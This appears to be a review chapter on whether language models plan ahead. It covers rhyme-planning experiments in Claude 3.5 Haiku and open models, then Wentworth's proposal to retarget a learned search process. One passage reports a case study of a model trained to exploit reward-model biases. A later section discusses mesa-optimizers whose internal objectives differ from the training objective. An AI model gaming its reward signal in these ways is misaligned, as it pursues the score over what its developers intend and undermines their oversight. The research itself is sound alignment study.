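They first tried this on an artificial task that rewards pre-caching. The model reads a list of random numbers, and at most positions it only has to repeat the current one. Occasionally it has to add up a sine function of each of the previous ten numbers, which is hard to do all at once. It is much easier if the model has already computed each sine when the number came up, although the sine was of no use at that point. The errors below are on a scale where always answering zero scores 1.26:

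| How often the model needs a sum | Chance that a given sine is never needed | Error, ordinary training | Error, myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 3% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.007 | 1.26 |

The ordinary models learned to compute the sines in advance even when nine in ten would go unused. Transformers can therefore learn to pre-cache when it helps enough on a task.

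Pre-caching seems to help much less on ordinary text. Myopic training reduced performance only slightly for GPT-2, a small language model, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. The reduction was no longer negligible for Pythia 2.8B, a larger model. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examined Gemma 2, an open model from Google, using linear maps that predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. The maps relied more on features that help predict the next token than on features that looked pre-cached, which the study describes as strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

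Both findings are averages over ordinary text, where rhyming couplets are rare, so a model could plan its rhymes and still show almost no pre-caching in these averages. Pre-caching also differs from planning. A stored sine isn't a plan, because it doesn't represent any future output. A planned word could be useful immediately, by affecting the next word, and then it would not count as pre-caching.

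### Decoding a word is not evidence of a plan

Hanna and Ameisen object to treating successful decoding as planning. A model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 doesn't need to plan, they point out, but a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens. They call a model's behaviour planning only if one internal representation meets two causal conditions, which the carrot couplet illustrates:

- **Forward planning.** The representation causes the model to produce a particular later word. For example, something that the model computes at the line break causes it to end the line with "rabbit".
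- **Backward planning.** The same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for the later one. "Rabbit" would have to influence words such as "like a starving", which make it a natural ending.

A representation can meet the first condition without the second. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it processes "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the representation need not affect the word in between, "is", which the model could predict without identifying the capital.

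Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment of Dong and colleagues to test whether its probes had found a plan. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduces an animal. Probes on the last token of the prompt predicted which of four common animals would appear. For Llama-3-8B, one of the models in the original study, the F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer but the first.

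They then paired prompts that led to different animals. While the model responded to one prompt, they replaced its activations at the last token, in every layer, with those from the other prompt. If the animal had depended on the information decoded by the probe there, the model should have introduced the other prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases in every model tested, and in most cases the animal did not change.

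This shows that the last token usually doesn't determine the animal by itself. It doesn't rule out a plan stored elsewhere, because the model could still read the other positions in the original prompt, which may hold the same information. Hanna and Ameisen also doubt that the model plans here because the sentences don't lead up to a particular animal. In one, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage, and a kitten or a mouse would have fitted just as well.

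### Tracing causes with a replacement model

Lindsey and colleagues tested both conditions in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced the model's output back to the internal features that contributed to it, without first choosing a word to probe for.

The units in a language model's MLP layers are hard to interpret because most of them respond to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a *replacement model*, which uses 30 million features to approximate what those layers do. As with the sparse autoencoder used on the maze-solving transformers, only a few features are active at once. The researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

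The replacement is imperfect, so for each prompt they add correction terms that make up the difference from the real model. They also copy the real model's attention weights for that prompt and hold them fixed. With these in place, the effect of one feature on another becomes simple to calculate. Hanna and Ameisen, who use a closely related method, describe the calculation, which amounts to

$$\text{effect of } s \text{ on } t = a_s\,(d_s \cdot g_t)$$

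Here $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature, $d_s$ is the vector that it adds to the residual stream, and $g_t$ is the direction that raises the later feature. If a feature for a rhyme sound has an activation of 4 and its vector matches the "rabbit" feature's direction with a score of 0.5, it contributes 2 to "rabbit". (These numbers are invented.)

The *attribution graph* is the network of all these contributions, from the words of the prompt to the output. The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers drop weak connections and group similar features by hand. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the simplified graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" and a more direct one from "Dallas" to "Austin".

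The graph describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the real one. To test it, the researchers change features in the real model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. In this example, when they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

### "Rabbit" and "habit" at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise its rhymes. An improvising model would write most of the line without regard to the rhyme, and features for sound and meaning would combine at the end to select "rabbit".

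The graph for "rabbit" leads back to the line break between the two lines. Features at "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for rhyming with that sound. These activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line has begun. When the model reaches the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features at the line break contribute to features that make it write "rabbit".

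Claude 3.5 Haiku can store information at a line break and use it at later tokens, even though the line break has no sound or meaning of its own. Lindsey and colleagues noticed in several case studies that the model keeps important information at line breaks and punctuation. The tree-climbing transformer similarly stored parts of its path at commas.

Causal tests support this account. Suppressing the planned words or the rhyme sound at the line break, or adding different ones there, strongly changed the probability of the final word. The researchers then tried one edit at each token in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and activating "green" with a feature they had found in another poem. The edit changed the final word only when they made it at the line break.

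The edit did not work a few words before the end of the line, where the word was about to come up. This suggests that the model's choice of ending depends on the feature for "green" at the line break in particular, which is good evidence of forward planning. If the feature just made the model more likely to write "green" anywhere, the edit should have worked at the later position too.

### Words that lead to the rhyme

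Lindsey and colleagues tested for backward planning by computing a second graph, for the word "like" in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features at the line break also appeared in this graph, where they activated a group of comparison features that promoted "like". These comparison features are usually active just before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the wording at this point to something that suits "habit".

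The researchers did not edit anything at the position of "like". Changing a later step altered an earlier one, as in the Sokoban agent's corridor levels.

When the model rewrote the whole line after an edit, it often built a different sentence around the new ending. The researchers estimated the probability of each final word in these tests from 500 samples.

An early "rabbit" feature might also represent the line's topic rather than its planned ending, since a line about rabbits will contain comparisons with rabbits. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in a single couplet, but only a planned rhyme has to come at the end of the line.

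### Two words in 25 poems

In the broadest test, Lindsey and colleagues took a random sample of 25 poems, activated either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and let the model write the next line. The model ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. If they tried each word once in every poem, that would be 35 successes in 50 attempts, so the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

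One poem begins "The silver moon casts its gentle light". Without an edit, the model continued "Illuminating the peaceful night". When an edit activated "green", the second line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which shares no opening words with the unedited line. When an edit activated "rabbit", the second line became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", which keeps the first two words of the unedited line but then leads to an ending the model was unlikely to choose without the edit.

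Neither new ending rhymes with "light". The edit therefore broke the rhyme, which was the reason for planning a word, but left the sentences grammatical. Either the model has no later check that the planned word rhymes, or the edit was too strong for such a check to matter.

The published successes also include a line that ends with "hare" after the researchers activated the "rabbit" feature. The feature may represent the animal as much as the word, which matters in a poem because "hare" and "rabbit" don't rhyme.

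The 70% figure measures how often the model follows a plan that someone gives it, and is weak evidence of how often it forms its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They suggest that the replacement model may lack features for some words, or that Haiku doesn't always plan. The figure also counts only final words, so it measures forward planning. The evidence for backward planning comes from the carrot couplet and from individual examples like those above.

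### Candidate words without candidate lines

The evidence for look-ahead is strong, because the model represents a later word and uses it to choose earlier ones. Whether this counts as planning depends on the definition. The model's behavior in the carrot couplet meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. But it falls short of the stricter definition Bush and colleagues applied to Sokoban, because a planned rhyme is a single word, not a sequence of actions, and the experiments don't show that the model works out the rest of the line at the line break.

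Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as considering several possibilities, since "rabbit" and "habit" are active together. This partly resembles search. But the same rhyme features activate both words, and the model may simply use the one with more support from the context. The experiments give no evidence that the model tries out a line for each word and keeps the better one.

### One model and a selected set of cases

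Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples in the paper are successes. They offer these case studies as proof that certain mechanisms exist. A few good examples are enough for that, but they can't show how common the mechanisms are.

The graphs also can't show why the model attended to the line break. They take the attention weights as given, so they can show only that information moved from there to the end of the line. The researchers also can't fully explain why a feature in the late layers makes "rabbit" less likely just before the model writes it. They suspect that the feature regulates the model's confidence.

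The experiments that involved editing the real model provide firmer evidence than the graphs, because they don't depend on the graphs being complete. But they still use features from the replacement model, and some edits in the paper had to be unnaturally strong. In a test on antonyms, for instance, the researchers had to set the new features to six times their normal activation.

Only Anthropic can run these experiments on Claude, because the model's weights are not public. Other researchers have looked for planned rhymes in open models, in studies such as *Where’s the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) and *What’s the plan?* (2026).

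Claude 3.5 Haiku is also an old model. Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the J-space, the small part of a model's internal activity that it can put into words, and reports that the model can use its contents flexibly. Once "France" is active there, for example, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. A planned rhyme needs some of the same flexibility, because one representation has to influence both the line's ending and the words before it. But recalling facts about France doesn't involve a word the model will write later, so this result doesn't extend the evidence on rhymes to newer models.

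### A goal that lasts one line

The planned word behaves much like the stored coordinates of the first toy agent. It is stored in an identifiable place, and the rest of the model produces the words that lead to it. When the researchers replace it, the model usually writes a different line that ends with the new word, without any edits to the words in between. In this narrow sense, the mechanism is goal-parameterized and retargetable.

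As with the tree-climbing transformer, such a variable would have been useful during training, because different poems need different endings. But the transformer's goal was given in the prompt, while Claude has to work out its own from the sound of the previous line and the poem's meaning.

The goal also specifies only how one line should end, and the model needs a new goal at the next line break. The variable can be set to "green" or "rabbit", but the experiments don't show that it could hold an instruction such as "avoid rhymes" or "make the reader sad". The aim of writing a rhyming couplet comes from the prompt and from what the model learned about poems in training, and replacing the planned word doesn't change that aim.

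Another case study in the same paper involves a longer-lasting goal. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's responses during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. A feature for these biases was active in all 100 short dialogues tested, whatever the subject, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the dialogue format. Suppressing this feature and several related ones cut the probability that the model would start such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

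This goal was only partly located in one place. The model had also learned to recommend chocolate in recipes, another of the supposed biases, and even suggested it as the best ingredient for a soup. Most of the support for that answer came from ordinary cooking features that did not depend on the bias features, but suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

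## Tests of rhyme planning in open language models

Lindsey and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents "rabbit" at the line break, before it writes the line that ends with that word. Four studies from 2026 looked for similar planning in models whose weights anyone can download. One calls such planning "a universal mechanism", while another finds no trace of a planned rhyme at the line break. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in where the researchers edited the models and what they counted as planning.

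The models belong to the Gemma (Google), Llama (Meta) and Qwen (Alibaba) families. Each name includes the model's size, so Gemma-3 27B has about 27 billion parameters.

### Moving a rhyme from one sound to another

*What’s the plan?*, from January, tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model from rhymes in "-ick" to rhymes in "-ain", it computes a vector from two groups of first lines:

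$$v = 1.5\,\left(\bar h_{\text{ain}} - \bar h_{\text{ick}}\right)$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{ain}}$ is the average activation at one position over lines that end in words such as "pain". The researchers add the vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. For each model, they use the layer where adding the vector works best. The main experiment covers ten rhyme families, with 85 lines per family to compute the vectors and 20 to test them.

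In one of the study's examples, Gemma-2 9B follows the line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When the researchers steer the model towards the rhyme "-ain", the second line ends "enduring sun and rain" instead.

Steering at the last word produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymes correctly without steering, except in the two models worst at rhyming. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-3 27B.

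Successful steering at the last word is weak evidence of planning by itself, because the vector may only make the model treat "brick" as though it sounded like "pain". A model that chose its rhyme at the end of the second line would then retrieve the wrong sound from "brick" and rhyme with that.

### Whether the line leads up to its rhyme

The study therefore also checked whether the earlier words of the second line prepare for the rhyme. It removed the first line and the final word, leaving "And stood for years, enduring every", and asked the model for the missing word. Nothing in this prompt calls for a rhyme, so if the model still picks words in "-ick" more often than chance, the words before the gap must favour them.

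All 23 models did better than chance on this *regeneration* test, where chance is how often words from the other rhyme families appear. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to the original one. This is good evidence of backward planning, although it doesn't show how early the planning starts. For example, "Enduring sun and" leads naturally to "rain", but the model may have planned that phrase only after writing "enduring".

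In Gemma-2 9B, the researchers traced part of the mechanism. After "enduring", the unsteered model's logit for "every" is 2.6 higher than for "sun", which means odds of about 13 to 1. Steering at the line break reverses this to 5.48 logits in favour of "sun", or about 240 to 1. With steering off, the researchers patched in the steered outputs of only two attention heads. This gave 4.61 logits in favour of "sun", which is 89% of the full change. In three other couplets, the two heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the change.

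These heads attend to the end of the first line from every token of the second, but they affect word choice only at some points, usually late in the line. This suggests that the model keeps the rhyme sound available throughout the second line and starts preparing for the rhyme a few words before the end.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Rhyming is hard for small models, so Hanna and Ameisen began their April study with a task that requires planning only one word ahead. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an", because the next word will be "accountant". They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a". The 14B model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the models in between did moderately well.

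Hanna and Ameisen looked inside the models using *transcoders*, auxiliary networks like the one behind the replacement model for Haiku. At the word "is", the 14B model has active features for accounting, and these activate features that promote "an". Setting such planning features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in examples where the models, including the 4B and 8B models, had failed.

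To test whether the accounting features raise the score for "an" directly or through intermediate features, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the edits while holding the model's other features fixed. The effects became much weaker, so they depend in large part on the intermediate features.

Another task begins "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", and the model should continue "is 1". Small models write "there are 1 dog". They get the subtraction right but don't use the answer to choose the verb. Results were weaker for Spanish articles, where the models had few planning features. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan task by task instead of acquiring one general mechanism.

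*What's the plan?* reports planning of this kind in smaller models too. Steering each model at the end of a question, for example from "an eye" towards "a heart", shifted its choice of article in all 23 models. The two studies set different standards for success. A model that nearly always writes "a" fails Hanna and Ameisen's test, but steering can still change how often it writes "an". The steering vector might also encode the article itself, in which case it would change "an" to "a" without any plan for the noun.

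A small experiment on Gemma-3 27B addresses a similar worry. For a question about seven keys of which four were lost, the model normally answers "Now there are 3". Steering at the question mark made it write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When the researchers typed "is" into the prompt instead, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have done more than change the verb. But this was a favourable example, and steering rarely changed the number across the test questions.

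### Fetching the rhyme near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 first lines of couplets and had each Qwen-3 model write the second line. The 14B model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. In one couplet, it followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

The attribution graphs suggest that the larger models start the second line with little planning. Partway through, features that detect the approaching end of the line become active. They cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and copy features for its sound, such as "-ayed", into the second line. These sound features stay active until the model writes a rhyming word.

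Edits to the models' features support this account. Boosting the features for an approaching line end, starting just after the third token, made every model except the smallest rhyme more than two words early. Suppressing the features cut those models' rhyming accuracy to below 20% on couplets they had previously rhymed.

Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which they count as forward planning. The edit also changed the words before the rhyme, and changed them earlier than random sampling did.

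To test whether the changed words prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers gave the model either the line it had written under steering or its original line, each without its last word, and kept the steering on. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often from both. The researchers conclude that the Qwen-3 models show little backward planning in couplets.

In a few couplets, features for a specific upcoming word were active. For instance, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen tested such features by using them to steer models partway through children's stories. At best, about 10% of the 14B model's outputs were coherent and contained the chosen word, with the preceding words adapted to suit it. The model may therefore plan short phrases, but rarely whole lines.

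### One couplet, two verdicts

The brick couplet shows how a model could pass the regeneration test and fail the one that Hanna and Ameisen used. Suppose a researcher has the two versions of the second line and removes the last word from each. The percentages below are invented, and give the chance that the model supplies a word in "-ain":

| Test | "enduring every ___" | "enduring sun and ___" | Verdict |
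|---|---|---|---|
| First line removed, no steering | 3% | 70% | The new words prepare for the rhyme |
| First line kept, steering towards "-ain" | 75% | 75% | The new words make no difference |

Without the first line, the model can predict the ending only from nearby words. "Sun and" strongly suggests "rain", while almost any word could follow "every". Steering makes the model favor words ending in "-ain", so "enduring every strain" would fit equally well.

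Strong steering towards the rhyme can hide what the context contributes, so the regeneration test is more sensitive to preparation. But this probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because steering reached only about 40% accuracy in the larger Qwen-3 models, leaving plenty of room for a better context to help. Those models may prepare less than Gemma-2 9B.

Hanna and Ameisen also gave the models the steered lines without steering, keeping the first line in place. The models then produced the original rhyme about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the original lines. The drop could mean that the words in the original lines favoured the original rhyme, but it is hard to interpret because Hanna and Ameisen had selected couplets that the models rhymed correctly.

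### Readable at the line break, used at the last word

In a study that appeared in May, Ma and Rui tried to locate the information that determines the rhyme. They call a position and layer a *planning site* if replacing the activations there with those from a couplet with a different rhyme makes the model switch to that rhyme. They tested 14 models from the Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

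The first tests used probes trained on 1,000 couplets and tested on 200. At least in the larger models, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word much better than a probe at the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, the gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead, about the distance from the line break to the rhyme, did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

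They then patched activations between first lines that mean nearly the same but end in different sounds. One pair ends in "a sudden sense of fright" and "a sudden sense of fear". Patching the activations at the last word of the "fear" version into the "fright" version can make the model write "and hoped that someone would appear" as the next line. Since both first lines are about being afraid, a change of topic is unlikely to explain the change of rhyme.

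The table shows how often the model switched to the other rhyme when Ma and Rui patched every layer at one position. Each figure comes from 100 samples, 20 for each of five pairs.

| Model | Last word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
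| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

In every model except Gemma-3 27B, patching the line break changed the rhyme in at most 7% of samples. These models include the largest Qwen-3 and Llama-3 models, where a probe could read the rhyme at the line break. The line break may copy information from the word before it without any later token using that copy.

These figures concern only the final rhyme. The prompts that Ma and Rui list already contain the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the patch could not change how the line begins. Their planning site is therefore evidence about where the model gets the rhyme, not about backward planning.

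### The exception, Gemma-3 27B

In Gemma-3 27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break during the forward pass. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the last word mattered most in the early layers. Its influence dropped sharply around layer 30, just as the line break's influence rose. Patching the line break at layer 33 changed the rhyme in 63% of samples (95% confidence interval: 48% to 78%).

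Ma and Rui traced this handoff to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 that attend from the line break to the last word. Patching the top three heads had almost no effect, but patching all five changed the rhyme in 46% of samples.

A stricter experiment isolated the path through these heads. The researchers changed only the last word and recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break. Inserting those outputs into an otherwise normal run changed the rhyme in 57% of samples, which is 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the best layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect. The percentages are rough because they come from only five pairs of lines, but the contrast with the other models is clear.

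Steering vectors gave the same picture for the largest model in each family. The exception also matches *What’s the plan?*, where Gemma-3 27B was one of the two models that responded strongly at the line break. (Ma and Rui did not test the other, Gemma-2 9B.)

In that study, Gemma-3 27B could still rhyme well when attention to either the last word or the line break was blocked, but not when both were blocked. So the line break supplies the rhyme in this model, but it isn't the only position that can.

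### An injected word that only opens the line

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, September 2026) followed the Haiku experiment more closely by editing features for individual words. It covers seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, using four models with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion parameters.

Lindsey and colleagues had traced features back from a finished line, but the tools for that don't exist for these transcoders, so Jacopin searched for features whose output promotes words with a given rhyme. Then, at each token of the prompt in turn, Jacopin suppressed the features for the expected rhyme and activated one for a different word.

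In these first tests, the prompt stopped just before the rhyme. The edit worked only at the end of the prompt or one token before it, and had no effect at the line breaks or at the last words of earlier lines. The new word reached a substantial probability in only two of the seven combinations, 48% for Gemma-2 2B and 85% for Llama-3.2 1B, and stayed below 1% in the other five.

A separate analysis used three transcoders to test 444 pairings of a prompt with an injected rhyme. In all 247 pairings with a detectable effect, the injection worked best at the final token. Random features also have their largest effect there, so this result is less informative than it seems, but it again shows that the line break was inactive.

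A prompt that stops just before the rhyme leaves the model nothing to plan, so Jacopin also let the models write the whole line. In one poem for Gemma-2 2B, the third line ends in "about", and the model normally finishes with "Her heart was filled with doubt". When an edit at the line break injects "around", the model instead writes "Around the town, she went about", which starts with the injected word but still ends with the original rhyme sound.

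The injected word opened 703 of 720 lines from this model and transcoder. The number of lines ending in the new rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but many of those lines had repeated "around" or followed it with a rhyme. Among lines where the injected word did not appear before the ending, the count fell from 20 to 4. In total, Jacopin sampled 8,640 lines from four combinations of model and transcoder and found no sign that the edit redirected the rhyme.

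### "Not recovered" rather than refuted

Jacopin may have edited the wrong features. The search favoured features that make a model output a word immediately, and these may differ from features that represent a word for later use. The features for the original rhyme were inactive at the point where the edits worked, so suppressing them steered the model away from that rhyme and didn't remove an existing plan.

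Jacopin therefore ran a patching test that does not use features. In pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, the test copied all the activations at the line break from one poem into the other. Gemma-2 2B switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. The experiment was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%.

The activations at the line break differed between the poems, so they carried some information about the preceding word, but the model didn't use it for the rhyme. Ma and Rui found the same gap in larger models between the information that can be read from the activations and the information the model uses.

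Jacopin describes the Haiku result as "not recovered" in these models rather than "refuted". The models are small, the patching test covers only one of them, and the transcoders may miss some kinds of plan. Jacopin had concluded in an earlier version of the paper that the models improvise their rhymes, but stopped presenting this as a finding after reviewers objected, because failing to find a plan doesn't prove there is none.

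The patching test also leaves the last word of the third line unchanged. If Gemma-2 2B relies on that word to choose the rhyme, as most of the models in Ma and Rui's study do, the rhyme would stay the same whether the model chose it early or late.

### Why the verdicts differ

| Study | Largest model | What the edit inserts | Effect on the rhyme | Do earlier words prepare for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
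| *What’s the plan?* | 32B | Average difference between two rhyme families | Strong at the last word in most models, and at the line break in two | Yes |
| Hanna and Ameisen | 14B | Features for sounds | About 40% switch at 8B and 14B | Little evidence |
| Ma and Rui | 70B | Activations from another couplet | Strong at the last word in most models, and at the line break in one | Not tested |
| Jacopin | 2.6B | Features for words, or activations from another poem | None at the line break | No sign of it |

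The studies appear to conflict mostly because they edited different positions. Edits at the end of the first line gave the most positive results, and edits at the line break gave the most negative. Studies that edited the same position in similar models mostly agree.

Model size also affects the results, but it doesn't fully explain them. Larger models generally rhyme better, and rhyme planning is hard to test in a model that rarely rhymes. On Jacopin's patching prompts, Llama-3.2 1B rhymed in at most 8% of lines. Hanna and Ameisen also found that forward planning improves with size before backward planning does.

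Use of the line break doesn't follow model size in the same way, since it appears in Gemma-2 9B but not in the larger Gemma-3 12B or Llama-3 70B. Something about the Gemma models' design or training may encourage it, but nobody has identified what. Tokenization may contribute, because Gemma-3's tokenizer separates the comma and the line break, while those of Qwen-3 and Llama-3 combine them. But the smaller Gemma-3 models also use separate tokens, so this can't be sufficient.

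The kind of edit matters because changing the rhyme sound is different from changing the chosen word. A steering vector averaged over many lines can change the sound while still allowing any word that fits. Each of Jacopin's features promotes particular words, which the model tends to output immediately.

*What's the plan?* tested whether steering at the line break could make models end a line with "night" instead of "light", or the reverse. Because the words rhyme, changing the rhyme sound alone would not produce the switch. This steering changed a word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2 9B and 50 in Gemma-3 27B, less than steering between rhyme families did. Even in these models, the line break seems to encode the rhyme sound more strongly than a particular word.

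### Planning a rhyme or choosing it at the last moment

All four studies are consistent with the claim that a rhyme can be readable from a model's activations at a position where the model doesn't use it. They also agree that the line break has no special role in most of the open models tested. None of them found the full pattern reported in Haiku, in which features active at the line break represent a particular word and shape the line that leads to it.

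There is also strong evidence that most models take the rhyme from the last word of the first line. It comes from two independent studies that used different kinds of edit, and Hanna and Ameisen's results are consistent with it. Jacopin's edits had no effect at the last words of earlier lines, but this is only weak evidence against the claim, because those edits injected features for particular words and may not have changed the sound that the model reads there.

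This counts as planning only if the stored sound affects the words between the two rhymes. A model that stores a sound and looks it up only when it needs the last word is improvising, even though editing the stored sound changes the ending. The regeneration results are evidence against pure improvisation, since the words before the rhyme make it more likely in all 23 models. However, the results are also consistent with preparation that begins only two or three words from the end, as in "sun and rain" or "in the night".

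The evidence so far best fits a middle position, in which the models keep the rhyme sound available from the start and the better ones begin to steer towards a suitable word shortly before the line ends. Researchers could test this by changing the stored sound after the model has written half of the second line. If the model still produced a natural line with the new rhyme, the ending was probably not yet fixed when the sound was changed. If it kept the old rhyme, or forced the new one into an unsuitable phrase, the ending had been fixed earlier.

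## How far the mechanisms can be redirected to new goals

The edits in these experiments mostly changed a move, a route or a word. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the alignment researcher Wentworth proposed aligning AI through a bigger change, replacing the goal of a whole system with an edit in one place. Wentworth's slogan for this was "Just Retarget the Search".

### Pointing a search process at a concept

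Wentworth had noticed that many complicated alignment schemes would work much better with good interpretability tools. He asked what such tools could achieve without the schemes. His answer has three steps:

1. Find the AI's internal concept of whatever it should pursue, such as what its user intends.
2. Find the internal search process that works out how to reach the AI's goals.
3. Rewire that process, or set its input, so that the concept becomes its goal.

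Redirecting these mechanisms to new goals relies on two assumptions. The first is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that very different minds learn roughly the same high-level concepts from the same world. If so, a capable AI should already contain a usable concept of its user's intentions. The second is that training produces a general-purpose search process whose goal can be replaced.

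Alignment researchers often divide their problem into *outer alignment*, which means choosing a goal that would be good for an AI to pursue, and *inner alignment*, which means getting the trained system to pursue that goal. The maze agent's running to the corner instead of the cheese was a failure of inner alignment. Wentworth argues that retargeting would eliminate the inner problem, because designers would set the goal directly, but would leave the outer problem unsolved.

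Wentworth thinks researchers would probably have to compose the target from the AI's existing concepts, since a ready-made one may not exist. They would also have to repeat the edit during training, before a misaligned system could emerge. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". He would not rely on the method for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. The proposal is still part of his research agenda in *The Plan − 2025 Update*.

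Wentworth argues that if either assumption fails, many rival schemes may fail too, or the system may be less dangerous, because dangerous intelligence might require retargetable search. Leela gives some reason to doubt the second possibility. Chess is a narrow skill, but Leela plays it strongly in a single pass, even though nobody has found a replaceable goal inside it.

### Why training might produce a learned optimizer

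The standard argument for the second assumption comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019), which distinguishes two levels of optimization. The *base optimizer* is the training process, which adjusts a network's weights to improve its score on the training objective. The trained network is a *mesa-optimizer* if it searches for plans or outputs that score well on an objective represented inside it. This internal objective may differ from the training objective.

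They argue that training tends to favour simple solutions, and that a network that can work out good behaviour when it needs it doesn't have to store all of that behaviour in advance. The toy agents on the five-by-five grid illustrate this compression. An agent that memorizes its moves needs a 25-entry table for each of the 25 cells it might have to reach, or 625 entries in all. On a ten-by-ten grid it needs 10,000. The agent that compares its position with a stored goal uses the same short rule on both grids.

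The saving mostly disappears if training uses only one goal, since one table may be simple enough. In a follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, Wentworth argues that even a single goal creates many smaller ones. Someone planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle might first find a route to Sacramento. A route-finder whose start and end points can be changed can solve both problems, so training may favour it over a process that can only find routes to Seattle.

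The Sokoban agent is some evidence that planning mechanisms can be redirected to new goals, because the same kernels extend routes towards any target. But its architecture applies the same weights at every square, so training didn't have to discover that kind of reuse.

Wentworth also uses "search" in an unusually broad sense. His general-purpose search is any process that takes a goal from a fairly wide range and returns a plan that achieves it, whether or not it generates and compares complete candidate plans. The tree-climbing transformer does a very narrow version of this, accepting any leaf as its goal and returning a path without comparing alternatives. Conversely, a network could compare many plans by a standard that can't be changed, so evidence that a network compares candidate plans, such as the competition between routes in the Sokoban agent, is not evidence that it can be retargeted.

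### Heuristics built for the old goal

In the comments on Wentworth's proposal, Mark Xu objects that efficient optimizers depend on heuristics specialized for their goal. Stockfish combines a search that could in principle pursue any goal with rules for judging whether a position is likely to win. If its goal were instead to maximize its pawns, those rules would no longer help, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. (Players can't gain pawns beyond the eight they start with, so a nontrivial version of this goal would be to keep as many as possible.) Finding equally good heuristics for pawns would probably require a separate learning process.

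The search method A* shows what happens when only the goal changes. A* explores the option $n$ with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost of getting to $n$ and $h(n)$ is a heuristic estimate of the cost from there to the goal. Take a corridor of squares numbered 1 to 9, with the start at square 5. The heuristic gives distances to an old goal at square 9, and someone moves the goal to square 1 without updating it. A* first explores squares 6, 7, 8 and 9, because they still look promising, and only then turns back. It examines all nine squares. With an updated heuristic it would have gone straight to the goal and examined five.

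In a corridor the old heuristic wastes only a few steps. If every step offered three choices, an exhaustive search ten steps deep would have to examine 59,049 sequences. Xu expects good heuristics to multiply a system's speed in this way, so that retargeted systems couldn't compete with specialized ones.

Wentworth replies that a system can generate its heuristics from the goal. In *problem relaxation*, it ignores some constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses the solution as a guide to the full one. If it ignores the walls of a maze, the shortest path is a straight line, so straight-line distance is a useful heuristic for the real maze. The system can recalculate this distance for any goal. Wentworth adds that many heuristics depend on the environment more than on the goal. For a busy person, finding a free slot in the calendar is a good first step in planning a shopping trip, a meeting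 or a cinema visit.

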